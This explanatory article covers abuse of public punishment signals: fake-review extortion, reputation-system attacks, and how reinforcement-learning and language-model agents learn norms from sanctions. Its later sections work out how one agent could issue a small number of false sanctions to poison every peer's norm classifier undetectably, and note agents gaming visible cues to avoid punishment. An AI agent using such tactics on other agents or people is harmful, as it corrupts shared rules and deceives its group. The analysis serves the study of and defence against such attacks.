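# How Strategic Agents Exploit Public Punishment Signals

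## What a public punishment signal is and how it can be abused

A public punishment signal is a record or broadcast, open to everyone in a group, of who punished whom and in what situation. Examples include one-star reviews on Google Maps, drivers honking at a car blocking a junction (for those within earshot), and a workplace regulator naming an offending factory in the local paper. People learn from these signals what the group disapproves of and whom to avoid, often without having met the offender. This makes the signals useful but also worth abusing, because anyone who can trigger a visible punishment can mislead all the onlookers at once. Computer scientists have mostly studied the problem as attacks on reputation systems, the software that turns ratings into scores for sellers, restaurants or file-sharers. Psychologists and economists have studied what bystanders learn from seeing a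 punishment, and AI researchers have built artificial agents that learn how to behave by watching one another get punished.

### Cost and message

A sanction is an act that makes someone worse off and expresses disapproval of what they did. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both parts with a car horn. The noise is unpleasant in itself, but most of the unpleasantness comes from knowing that drivers honk to admonish bad driving. The horn works as a punishment because drivers share that understanding. A public sanction signal is a record or broadcast of sanctions that every participant can see.

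Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, measured how punishment changes onlookers' beliefs. They gave 358 people short stories about invented societies, in which an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar ("daxing", for instance) and takes away all, half or none of that person's goods. When participants believed that the authority cared about justice, those who did not know whether daxing was wrong tended to conclude from a punishment that it was, and more so when the punishment was harsh. When the story presented the authority as not much concerned with fairness, the effect of punishment on beliefs about the act fell by a little under half. Participants also saw an authority who punished a harmless act as biased against the target.

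In a second experiment, with 535 people, onlookers learned more about how wrong an act was when an ally of the target punished it than when a competitor did. A rival who wants a punishment to convince people therefore has a reason to hide the rivalry. The experiments used hypothetical stories, so the effects may differ in size on a page of restaurant reviews, though their direction seems likely to be the same.

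### One accusation, from accuser to onlooker

In late October 2025, the Google rating of Provenance, a small restaurant in Philadelphia, fell overnight from 4.8 stars to 3.9. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google review scammers target some of Philly's top restaurants* (2025) traced the fall to 39 one-star reviews. One complained that a delivery "came cold and soggy", although Provenance serves only tasting menus at $225 per person. A fortieth review contained an offer to remove the others.

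The accuser is whoever files the report, rating or punishment that enters the signal, which in this case is whoever ran those accounts. The man who offered to remove the reviews told the Inquirer that he did not know who had posted them. The target is the party accused, in this case the restaurant.

An aggregator is the rule that combines many accusations or ratings into the one score or verdict the public sees. ENISA's *Reputation-based Systems* (2007), a security analysis from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes rules that range from a plain average to schemes that weight votes by their age or by how much the community trusts the voter. The rule determines how much damage a false report does. If the restaurant's score is a plain average of 4.8, a one-star review is 3.8 points below it and a five-star review is only 0.2 points above it, so it takes about nineteen perfect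 reviews to cancel one bad one. Canceling 39 one-star reviews would take roughly 740. A target with a higher score would need even more perfect reviews to cancel each bad one.

The enforcer is the person, platform or AI system that decides whether an accusation leads to a penalty. Here it is Google, which decides which reviews stand. Owners had to flag the fake reviews one at a time and wait, and most were still online the following Monday. Google removed them hours after the Inquirer published its story. The volume of reviews partly explains the delay. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google blocked or removed over 292 million policy-violating reviews in 2025 and published more than a billion. Many of the rejected reviews were presumably fake praise. In April 2026, Google announced that it would pause new reviews on a business's page after a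 sudden spike of spam and post a notice telling customers why.

A learner is any participant that changes its behaviour, or its judgement of others, after observing the signal. Most learners at the end of this chain see very little. The owner of Mish Mish, another of the targeted restaurants, said of people choosing where to eat, "They just see a number." Lowering the average rating was enough, so the fake reviewers didn't have to persuade any diner that the food was bad.

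Even a single complaint can do its target a lot of harm. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) found that an eBay seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8% after the first negative rating. Later negative ratings arrived faster but did much less harm, so an attacker in such a market gains the most by targeting a seller who has no negative ratings yet.

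Vinitsky and colleagues formally define the signal at each moment as a set of entries of the form (*i*, *j*, *c*, *z*). Each entry records that agent *i* had the chance to punish agent *j*. The context *c* is what *i* had observed up to then, and *z* is 1 if *i* punished *j* and 0 if it held back, which counts as approval. The signal is open to abuse because an entry contains no independent finding about whether *j* did anything wrong and no reason for *i*'s action, so learners have to infer both.

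Another weakness of review sites is that they don't record satisfied customers who write nothing. If Google's score for Provenance was a plain average, the 39 fake reviews were combined with only about 125 earlier ones, however many people had eaten at the restaurant.

### Why groups make punishment public

A group might prefer to punish in private because of these openings, but publicity also deters people whom the punisher never deals with. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, which in 2009 began sending press releases to local media after inspections that ended in large fines. The cutoff was a fine of about $40,000, and chance largely determined which facilities near it got a press release, so Johnson could compare what happened around those that did and those that didn't. One press release led other facilities to improve as much as 210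 extra inspections would have. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson teaches, puts the effect at 73% fewer violations among similar facilities within five kilometres, with weaker effects out to fifty. The evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers.

Those press releases followed real inspections. But the neighbouring firms probably did not recheck the inspectors' findings before changing their own practices, so a convincing false report might also have led them to change.

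A second reason is privacy. Many methods for getting artificial agents to cooperate require each agent to see the others' rewards, the numbers that encode what each one is trying to achieve. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that companies may regard those numbers as proprietary or may have built them from users' personal data. They add that a designer may want to change one agent's goals without disrupting the whole system. Human drivers could not publish their rewards at all, but a human and a self-driving car can both honk and detect a honk. Public sanctions may be the only information a mixed group can share. The DeepMind team's agents learn from these sanctions by training a classifier to predict what the group would punish.

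ENISA also contrasts reputation systems with password systems, which keep intruders out and fail once somebody gets past them. A reputation system lets everyone in, allows them to act until they misbehave, and relies on publicising the misbehaviour. This takes few resources and scales, but attackers are already inside and have the same right to accuse others as everybody else.

### What attackers want

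The most obvious aim is to harm a rival. *Did these high-profile Hollywood celebrities really provide online reviews* (Foran, 2026), a Canadian consumer report, describes review rings that sell negative reviews to businesses that want to hurt competitors. Other attackers want money from the target. The man who contacted the Philadelphia restaurants asked for $250. Axios' *Fake reviews, real consequences for Chicago restaurants* (2025) describes a Chicago owner who received 15 one-star reviews within a few hours, then a demand for $200 to remove one. The two motives are hard for outsiders to tell apart, partly because extortionists blur them on purpose. A volunteer investigator told the Inquirer that scammers often claim a competitor hired them, which tempts the victim into talking.

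Some attackers are trying to escape punishment themselves. If the people who complained about them lose standing, those complaints may count for less.

An attacker can also use punishment to influence the rule that everyone else learns. For example, a trader who wants competitors to stop offering discounts might arrange for a few discounters to suffer visible penalties. The remaining traders may conclude that the market disapproves of discounting, without the attacker accusing any of them. The trader is hypothetical, but Radkani and colleagues did produce the learning step. They showed four harsh punishments in a row to people who were unsure about daxing but trusted the authority. By the end, these people condemned daxing about as strongly as a group that had heard from the start that it was harmful.

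### The 2009 classification of attacks

The standard list of attacks comes from a computer science paper, *Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009). Hoffman and colleagues assume that every attacker is a legitimate member of the system who acts either selfishly, for gain, or maliciously, to damage others or the system. They distinguish five classes of attack, which differ considerably in how they use punishment.

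- **Slandering** is the one built on punishment. Attackers submit false negative feedback to lower someone else's reputation, usually in groups, because a single report tends to have little effect.
- **Whitewashing** is an escape from punishment. The attacker exploits others until its reputation collapses and then repairs it, often by rejoining under a new name. It can involve punishment too, since a whitewasher may slander those who complained, so that a system which weights opinions by the standing of their authors discounts the complaints.
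- **Self-promotion** uses fake praise. No one gets punished, although enough praise can drown out deserved complaints.
- **Orchestrated attacks** combine methods and divide up the roles. One team may praise its own members while another slanders honest participants. A colluder can also punish somebody who had complained about a different colluder, which leaves no direct link between the two for an investigator to find.
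- **Denial of service** stops the system from calculating or distributing reputations at all. Offenders can then carry on for a while without anyone seeing their record.

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (2009) defines denial of service more narrowly than the same authors' 2007 technical report. The report also included attacks that lower a victim's reputation until the victim can no longer use the system. The survey leaves these out, so locking someone out through false reports now falls under slandering. ENISA calls this "denial-of-reputation".

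Slandering also exposes a trade-off that no choice of aggregator removes. The more strongly a system reacts to negative feedback, the sooner it stops real offenders, but the more easily a group of liars can harm an honest member. Hoffman and colleagues add that when a group slanders one member but behaves well in every other respect, the data may look just as they would if that member had deserved the negative feedback. A designer can rule out slander by accepting only positive feedback, but then honest participants can no longer warn anyone.

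The classification omits two ways to abuse a punishment signal. It treats slander only as false data, but a rival can also bait someone into a real violation and then report it truthfully. It also has no class for threats, where the victim may pay before anyone files a report, though ENISA does treat extortion as a separate threat.

### Honest error and misdirected anger

Many wrong accusations involve no abuse. Vinitsky and colleagues note that a driver may honk to warn of danger and the driver in front may still feel punished. A bystander could misread the honk in the same way.

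People who are sincerely angry can also punish the wrong party. Cork N Crust, a pizzeria in Bellevue, Kentucky, received one-star reviews condemning how it treated its staff, according to the Cincinnati news outlet CityBeat. The reviewers had apparently meant Cork & Crust in Newport News, Virginia, where a former employee had posted that the owner fired her by text message after she asked for her pay. The post drew more than 18,000 likes, and some of the anger reached restaurants with similar names in two other states.

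Bias distorts the signal less visibly. *Social Status and Peer-Punishment* (Jann and Coutts, 2017) revisits a 1968 experiment in which a car blocked an intersection and researchers recorded the honking. Other motorists punished the driver more when the car looked cheap. The offence was real, and presumably so was the irritation, but anyone judging the drivers by the number of honks would have overestimated how much worse the driver of the cheap car had behaved.

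A false accusation is a report or sanction whose author knows that the target did not do what it implies. An honest mistake may harm the target just as much, and an aggregator that sees only a star rating cannot tell the two apart. The distinction matters mainly for defence, because an attacker may study the platform's filters to get past them, whereas a confused reviewer does not, and can withdraw the review on learning of the mistake.

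Deliberate abuse takes five main forms, which differ in the false belief they create in onlookers. One attack can combine several forms. For example, the attack on Provenance combined false accusations with a demand for money, and also with fake identities if one person ran all 39 accounts.

| Form of abuse | What happens | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| False accusation | The accuser reports something that the target did not do | The accusation |
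| Sybil identities | One party accuses through many accounts that look independent | The number of accusers |
| Sanction ring | Separate parties agree to punish outsiders and shield one another | The accusers' independence |
| Provoked sanction | A rival baits the target into a violation, or makes it appear to have committed one | The target's responsibility |
| Threat | The accuser uses a sanction, or the prospect of one, to extract money or silence | The accuser's apparent motive |

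## How artificial learners build a rule from public sanctions

Vinitsky and colleagues first proposed that separately trained agents share only their sanctions, and they built agents to test whether this is enough to produce cooperation. The agents use reinforcement learning, so they start by acting at random and gradually do more of whatever earns them reward. Earlier methods had agents share at least their rewards. Some trained all the agents together in a simulator with pooled information, then had them act alone. A few let each agent see the networks that chose everyone's actions. Agents that shared nothing usually failed to learn to cooperate when cooperating lowered an individual's own reward.

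In Vinitsky and colleagues' Classifier Norm Model, each agent has its own norm classifier, a neural network trained on past sanctions to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent earns a bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicts the group would punish.

### The game in words and symbols

A Markov game is a standard mathematical description of several agents acting in a changing world. Each agent sees part of the world's current state *s*, chooses an action and receives a reward. The agents' actions together determine the next state, with some randomness. Vinitsky and colleagues add punishment to this game.

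A sanctioning opportunity is a pair (*i*, *j*) in which agent *i* could punish agent *j* with its next action, and *J*(*s*) is the set of all such pairs in state *s*. The agents punish by firing a short-range beam ("zapping"), so *i* has an opportunity to punish *j* whenever *j* is in range. Other versions of the game need not involve distance. For example, a diner can punish a restaurant by leaving a one-star review several days after the meal.

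In the experiments, the context *c* is only what *i* sees at that moment, instead of its full history, because the agents change colour according to what they have recently done. The paper compares this to a child who has stolen a cookie and still has chocolate on their face, which reveals the theft even to people who didn't see it. The label *z* is 1 for a zap and 0 otherwise.

One step later, every agent receives the whole set of entries:

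*B*(*s*) = { (*i*, *j*, *c*, *z*) for every pair (*i*, *j*) in *J*(*s*) }

Suppose agent 3 zaps agent 7, while agent 5 has agent 9 in range and does nothing. If those were the only two opportunities to zap, all the agents would receive (3, 7, *c*, 1) and (5, 9, *c*′, 0), where *c* and *c*′ are what agents 3 and 5 saw, and the final 1 or 0 records whether they zapped. The model assumes that all agents know which acts are sanctions, so they don't have to work out whether a zap is a reprimand or a warning, as drivers do with a honk.

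### Training step by step

Training runs in segments of 100 steps. In each segment, the software finds every moment when an agent's beam was ready and another agent was in range, and records whether the agent fired. Sixteen agents can generate up to 1,600 of these events per segment.

For each event, the classifier takes the image that the potential punisher saw and outputs a probability *p* that the group would punish. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over events:

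loss = −*z* log *p* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *p*)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent fired, the loss is about 0.1 if it did and about 2.3 if it didn't. Because confident mistakes produce large losses, the network learns to match its predictions to what agents do.

The formula contains *c* and *z* but not *i* or *j*, so the classifier doesn't use the names of the accuser and the target, even though the broadcast includes them. Fifty zaps from one agent therefore affect the classifier's training about as much as one zap from each of fifty agents in the same situations.

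In a further adjustment described in the paper's appendix, the software samples 32 zaps and 1,024 decisions to hold back for each update. It gives the two groups equal total weight, presumably because zaps are much rarer, so each sampled zap counts as much as 32 sampled decisions to hold back. With this weighting, an ideal classifier predicts disapproval wherever agents zap more often than their overall average. Suppose agents zap at 2% of all opportunities but at 3% of those involving a grey agent. The classifier will then put the probability of disapproval for grey agents at about 0.6, even though agents held back at 97% of the opportunities to zap one.

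The classifier's prediction then feeds into the agent's own reward through a bonus or penalty that the paper calls a pseudoreward:

| What the agent does | Classifier's probability | Pseudoreward |
|---|---|---|
| Zaps | 0.5 or higher | +α |
| Zaps | Below 0.5 | −β |
| Does not zap | Any | 0 |

Vinitsky and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 0.4 in one game, and to 1 and 2 in the other. Because β is twice α in both games, an agent that zapped without regard to its classifier would break even on the pseudoreward only if the classifier happened to agree with two-thirds of its zaps. An agent could avoid any loss on the pseudoreward by never punishing anyone.

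Agents learn to obey the rule from other agents' zaps, since the pseudoreward doesn't reward their own obedience. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark that fades after 50. A target zapped again before the mark fades loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25 steps.

Partway through training, the researchers freeze the classifier, so each agent's learned rule stays fixed while its behaviour continues to adapt. They do this because once punishment has stopped agents from doing something, the classifier gets no new examples of it and may stop classifying it as disapproved. The main text puts the freeze at 50 million steps, though the appendix lists 100 million for the larger game. The researchers chose the point at which the classifier's accuracy, averaged over zaps and non-zaps, passed 90% in an unfrozen run.

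### Two games and their results

In both test games, agents must agree on one kind of work, and each agent does better if the others do that work.

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field with 384 berry sites, and they can replant any site with red, green or blue berries. Eight agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other eight get 2 for green and 1 for any other. Berries of a colour grow back faster when more sites share that colour, so a field of one colour produces roughly three times as much as an evenly split one. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey after eating, so a grey agent is probably eating berries that others planted.

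The other game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has fewer agents. They earn 1 point for each apple they eat, and apples grow only if the group clears one of two kinds of pollution more than the other.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared their classifier agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm without the pseudoreward. They ran the berry game with 20 random seeds (starting values for the program's chance events) and the pollution game with 10. In the berry game, the classifier agents brought the leading colour to more than half of the field on average, and the group's total reward rose. In the pollution game, they settled on one kind of pollution and again collected more reward. These totals include the harm from zaps and exclude the pseudoreward, so the gain isn't just a result of rewarding agents for punishing.

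Agents zapped about as often as before in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from a change in how they used zaps. The paper describes a bandwagon effect. Some behaviour attracts slightly more zaps than others, perhaps by accident, and every classifier picks up the pattern. The pseudoreward then encourages agents to zap that behaviour more, and they learn to avoid it. Results still varied a lot from run to run, and one berry group eventually fell back into complete free-riding.

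### Public against local sanctions, and two other tests

The researchers also changed the design in three ways to see which parts mattered. They tested each change in ten runs, only in the pollution game.

In one version, each agent learned only from sanctions it observed itself. These groups did better than agents without the pseudoreward but worse than groups with public sanctions. Each classifier had far fewer examples, which may have made its estimate of the rule noisier. This comparison is the paper's most direct evidence that publicity helps learners, but no agent in it was trying to deceive the others. When sanctions are public, a misleading zap reaches every classifier instead of only those nearby.

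Leaving the classifier unfrozen did much more damage. Total reward rose sharply at first and then quickly dropped. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why, but they offer two explanations. The classifier may have lost the ability to classify a behaviour that had disappeared. Or, once most agents were cooperating, random exploratory zaps may have landed mainly on cooperators and trained it to mark them for punishment. If the second explanation is right, accidental zaps alone can make a useful rule target the agents who follow it.

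The last change set both α and β to 0.9. Total reward fell slightly but stayed above that of the agents without the pseudoreward. Since an apple is worth 1 point, an agent could now gain from a zap that contradicted its classifier's output if that won it one more apple. The test changed both the size and the ratio of the pseudorewards, so it can't show which mattered.

### Blue berries and fights over food

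Some groups in the berry game settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early on and zap free-riders, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the group keeps planting it. Switching the whole field from blue to red would double the value of each berry for half the agents and leave the other half no worse off. But an agent that starts replanting alone risks being zapped by all the others. An attacker who wanted a group to adopt a bad rule might only have to start the kind of early pattern that arose here by chance.

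*The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point more generally, using a later model. Every member of the group applies one shared table that lists how much each role, such as farmer or soldier, should reward or punish each other role, and members cannot choose whether to sanction. An evolutionary algorithm changes the table at random and keeps changes that raise the group's payoff, with a penalty for complicated tables. Under the resulting tables, self-interested agents took on necessary but badly paid work. Yaman and colleagues note that, given a suitable table, sanctions could teach the group any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group.

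The other finding relevant to abuse is that the record doesn't distinguish punishment from competition. Agents in both DeepMind games also zap one another just to compete for food, since a frozen rival can't eat, and every such zap is recorded as disapproval of whatever the rival was doing. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first rule the classifiers learn may be something like zapping an agent that might compete with you for a visible berry. An agent that zaps to get more food thus helps shape what all the agents learn to classify as wrong, and others then receive the pseudoreward for zapping in similar situations.

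Agents also learned to game the visible evidence that others used to judge them. In an earlier version of the berry game, they recoloured berries rapidly to avoid looking like free-riders. The researchers stopped this by making agents less likely to turn grey as the field became more uniform.

The 2021 paper does not test strategic accusers. All the agents in a group have the same design, and none has the task of misleading the others' classifiers. Training also gave them little reason to learn to do this on their own, because each agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for almost nothing. Changing what other agents believe takes far longer than that. The absence of deliberate manipulation in these games is therefore weak evidence about how agents that plan further ahead would behave.

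### Practice in punishing

Artificial agents have to learn to punish well, and Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that pointless rules can help them learn it. Their paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, describes a world where agents eat berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and a hundred steps after an agent eats it, later berries are worth only 1 point. The delay makes it very hard to work out which berry caused the drop.

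The researchers compared three conditions. The first had no rules, the second made eating the poisonous berry taboo, and the third, the "silly rule" condition, also made eating one harmless berry taboo. An agent that ate a taboo berry was marked by a colour change that the other agents could see but it could not. A punished agent always lost 35 points. The punisher lost 20 points if the target was unmarked and gained 15 if it was marked.

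Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and their groups then earned more than groups without rules, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. More surprisingly, groups with the extra, useless taboo earned the most for a while in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage over the single-taboo groups in three of them, two of which remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They ran 15 populations under each of these two sets of rules.

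The proposed explanation is that two taboos produce more offenders early on, which gives everyone more practice in spotting and hitting marked agents. This skill carries over from one rule to another, whereas agents have to learn to obey each rule separately. Once offenders can expect quick punishment, they learn faster what to avoid, including the poison. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could have been due to chance.

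The benefit comes with a risk, because agents that are good at enforcement enforce any rule they get. They treated the harmless berry the same way as the poisonous one. If someone could add their own rule to the list, the agents would competently enforce that too.

False accusations, however, were a losing strategy in this world. The software marked only real offenders, and anyone who punished an unmarked agent lost 20 points, so agents learned very early to stop. The experimenters had also fixed the rules in advance, so mistaken punishments could not change what was taboo. The Classifier Norm Model has neither protection, because its agents infer the rule from the punishments themselves.

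### From classifiers to language models

Later researchers have mostly moved away from training a classifier on images. The agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) start by assuming that a shared set of norms exists and that most others comply with it. They then use probability theory to infer which norms best explain the compliance and violations they observe, so ordinary behaviour counts as evidence. If most of a population openly does something, such a learner should be harder to convince that the behaviour is forbidden, although assuming a shared code could also lead the learner to trust a crowd that is wrong.

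*Normative Modules* (2024) describes agents built on language models that learn, by watching their peers, which of several institutions the group treats as authoritative. These agents coordinate their sanctions on that institution's rulings and ignore the others, and their cooperation was more stable than that of agents without this ability. An attacker would presumably have to capture or imitate the trusted institution, because accusations from elsewhere would have less influence.

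In the Classifier Norm Model, a zap both lowers the target's reward and provides a training label for everyone. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) instead describes agents that work with language, and treats a sanction as information that enters an agent's memory and makes the condemned behaviour a less likely continuation of what the agent is doing. The target need not hear the sanction. When someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister suffers nothing, but the friend's idea of proper conduct for prime ministers may change. The theory predicts that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by observing its sanctions, though the paper presents this as a conjecture.

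Making sanctions public may also change how often agents punish. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) placed language-model agents in a game where one player could punish another's selfishness. When others could see the decision, 64.8% of the agents punished, compared with 48.9% when nobody could. The agents also treated willingness to punish as a sign of trustworthiness, as people had in an earlier experiment. Some publicly recorded punishments may therefore reflect a wish to look good more than disapproval of the act. The players were simulated, so the difference between public and private punishment is a prediction about people that still needs testing.

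*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can learn a norm from public sanctions. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated place such as a café or a post office, where scripted regulars follow a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm about, for example, which door to use or what shape the queue should take. A red X appears on anyone who breaks the norm. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the model has to complete new tasks without any violations. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, did this in 55.3% of episodes when the layout was familiar. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its difficulty lay in working out the rule.

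The models learned mainly from their own punishments. Their beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw others make 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this, but revised the belief only after one of its own moves was punished. Human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or on both others' experience and their own. Fine-tuning a small model on related tasks raised its success rate from zero to 13.7%, but did not make it noticeably better at learning from others.

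These models may be harder than the DeepMind agents to mislead by punishing strangers, because the DeepMind agents' classifiers gave a zap the same weight no matter whom it hit. Falsely sanctioning the model itself might work better. Li and colleagues did not test either possibility, because every red X in their simulation marks a real violation.

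## How false sanctions change the rule that everyone learns

Vinitsky and colleagues never included an agent that sanctions falsely, but their published formula for training the classifiers allows a rough estimate of what one could do. The formula suggests that one agent out of sixteen could teach the other fifteen to punish a harmless behaviour, using a little over 1% of the group's opportunities to zap. This estimate is not an experimental result, and real training would be messier.

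### The threshold

The loss in the paper's appendix averages punishments and decisions not to punish separately. An attacker needs far fewer false sanctions to change the learned rule under this loss than under the unweighted one in the main text.

Let *r*(*c*) be the share of opportunities in context *c* at which agents punish, *r̄* the same share across all contexts, and *w*(*c*) the fraction of all opportunities that occur in *c*. Then *c* accounts for a fraction *A* of all punishments and a fraction *B* of all decisions to hold back:

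*A* = *w*(*c*) *r*(*c*) / *r̄*

*B* = *w*(*c*) (1 − *r*(*c*)) / (1 − *r̄*)

If the classifier outputs a probability *p* of disapproval in this context, the context adds −*A* log *p* − *B* log(1 − *p*) to the loss. This is smallest when *p* = *A* / (*A* + *B*). Agents earn the bonus for punishing when *p* is at least 0.5, which happens when *A* is at least as large as *B*. That condition simplifies to:

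*r*(*c*) ≥ *r̄*

Agents must punish the behaviour at least as often as average. Under the unweighted loss, the best *p* is *r*(*c*), and agents would have to punish it at half of all opportunities.

The same rule holds for classifiers in general. *AutoBalance* (2022) notes that a classifier maximises ordinary accuracy by picking the most probable label, but maximises balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each label) by first dividing each label's probability by its overall frequency, then picking the label with the highest result. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, derive a matching result for a loss that gives errors on rare labels more weight. Designers have good reason to weight errors this way, since unweighted training tends to neglect rare cases such as fraud.

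Some behaviour is always at or above the average, so an ideal classifier that uses this rule will predict disapproval of something even in a group that has almost stopped punishing.

### A worked example

Suppose the agents in the berry game get 10,000 opportunities to punish before the researchers freeze the classifier. An attacker that prefers red berries wants the others to stop planting green ones, so it zaps green planters an extra 120 times.

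| Target's behaviour | Opportunities | Sanctions before | Sanctions after | Rate before | Rate after | *p* before | *p* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 10% | 10% | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Planting red | 4,000 | 40 | 40 | 1% | 1% | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Planting green | 4,000 | 40 | 160 | 1% | 4% | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| All | 10,000 | 280 | 400 | 2.8% | 4% | | |

The extra zaps bring both the rate for green planters and the overall average to 4%, exactly the threshold. The classifier still predicts disapproval of free-riding, so the group learns a useless rule in addition to its useful one. Under the unweighted loss, the attacker would have needed 1,960 false sanctions.

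If encounters are evenly spread among the 16 agents, each agent meets green planters 250 times. The attacker could deliver all 120 false zaps alone by zapping at about half of those meetings. The classifier doesn't use the accuser's name, so it makes no difference that every false zap comes from one agent. The false sanctions make up 1.2% of the opportunities but 30% of all punishments, so a person who read the list of punishments would probably notice them.

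The attacker has to get green planters punished at the same rate as everyone else combined (here 4%, or 240 times in 6,000 opportunities). Outlawing a rare behaviour therefore takes very few false sanctions. If agents met green planters only 400 times and punished them 4 times, while punishing other planters in 276 of 9,600 encounters, eight false sanctions would be enough. More honest data about other behaviours can also make the attack easier. Doubling the encounters with red planters, at the same 1% rate of punishment, lowers the average and cuts the number of false sanctions needed from 120 to 72.

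The calculation assumes that contexts stay fixed, that the network has enough capacity to learn a separate probability for each one, and that there is no sampling noise. These assumptions don't quite hold in the game. A zap freezes its target, which changes who meets whom. The classifier takes images as input instead of three categories, so the false sanctions might also affect how it classifies similar scenes, or lead it to classify green planting as forbidden in only some scenes. With noise, the attacker would want a margin above the threshold.

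The invented numbers also seem to understate how consistent honest punishment was. A classifier that predicted disapproval only of free-riding would have a balanced accuracy of 76% on the original data, whereas the DeepMind classifiers passed 90%. If all 280 honest sanctions had targeted free-riders, the figure would be 91%, and the attacker would need 187 false sanctions. One agent could still issue that many, which matters more than the exact number.

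### How the other agents spread the new rule

Once green planting crosses the threshold, the other agents have a reason to punish it too. In the berry game, an agent used to lose 0.4 points of pseudoreward for zapping a green planter, and now it gains 0.2. The change reaches all the agents at about the same time because they train their classifiers on the same broadcast.

Agents may also act on the changed rule quickly, because the network that chooses their actions receives the classifier's yes-or-no prediction as an input. An agent that has learned to zap free-riders when the prediction is yes might start zapping green planters with little further practice. These zaps are then broadcast as new evidence of disapproval. In the example, the attacker can stop once the group punishes green planters in 4% of encounters without its help. Below the threshold, agents lose pseudoreward if they copy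 the attacker, so a weak attack will probably fade.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) describes a similar loop. Software sends police to neighbourhoods with a record of crime, the police can only discover crime where they patrol, and their discoveries are fed back into the software.

Antivirus companies are a closer parallel, since they partly learn what to flag from one another. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus firm, created 20 harmless files, made its own product flag ten of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many companies' scanners. Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, the firm's own account, reports that within ten days up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. It attributes this to the way magazines compared antivirus products. Testers had too many files to check by hand, so they often relied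 on other scanners' results, and a company that correctly passed a harmless file could look worse than its rivals. The tests therefore worked much like a pseudoreward for agreeing with the group.

The rival firm ESET disputed how much the experiment proved. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010) notes that several companies flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one only called them suspicious. But it also cites a report that at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings, so the false label may have spread to harmless files that nobody had reported as malicious. Analysts from the two firms later agreed, in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that such errors can pass from one company to another.

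A cascade can start without anyone lying. The head of another Russian firm, Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the firm had sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and had said openly that they were clean. Seven products still flagged the files, and a week later half of the products did.

### Freezing the classifier, or never freezing it

If the attack comes before the freeze, later evidence cannot change the agents' classifiers, and each agent continues to earn a bonus for zapping green planters. Agents may still zap less if zapping stops being worthwhile, so the rule can weaken in practice, but the attacker's departure doesn't undo it. The group's habits also form before the freeze. In the berry game, most of the change in planting took place in the first 100 million steps, which is when the appendix puts the freeze for that game.

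An attack that begins after the freeze cannot change the learned rule. Freezing therefore protects the group from later attackers, but it also makes any changes from earlier attacks permanent.

A classifier that never freezes can recover from an attack, but anyone can attack it again, and more easily as the group behaves better. Suppose free-riding has nearly disappeared and agents punish only 0.1% of their other encounters. Four punishments in 4,000 meetings with green planters would then reach the threshold. Accidental zaps alone could do this, which makes it more plausible that they caused the collapse of Vinitsky and colleagues' unfrozen groups.

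Recovery could also be slow. New examples of agents planting green without being punished would correct the classifier, but it receives none if every agent stops planting green.

### Label-flipping attacks on other classifiers

Security researchers have studied a similar attack called label-flipping, in which someone changes only the labels on training examples. A false zap does the same by changing the label on a real encounter from 0 to 1. A typical label-flipper has to falsify a record, but the record of a false zap is accurate because the agent really did zap a green planter. An audit that compared the database with events in the game would therefore find nothing wrong.

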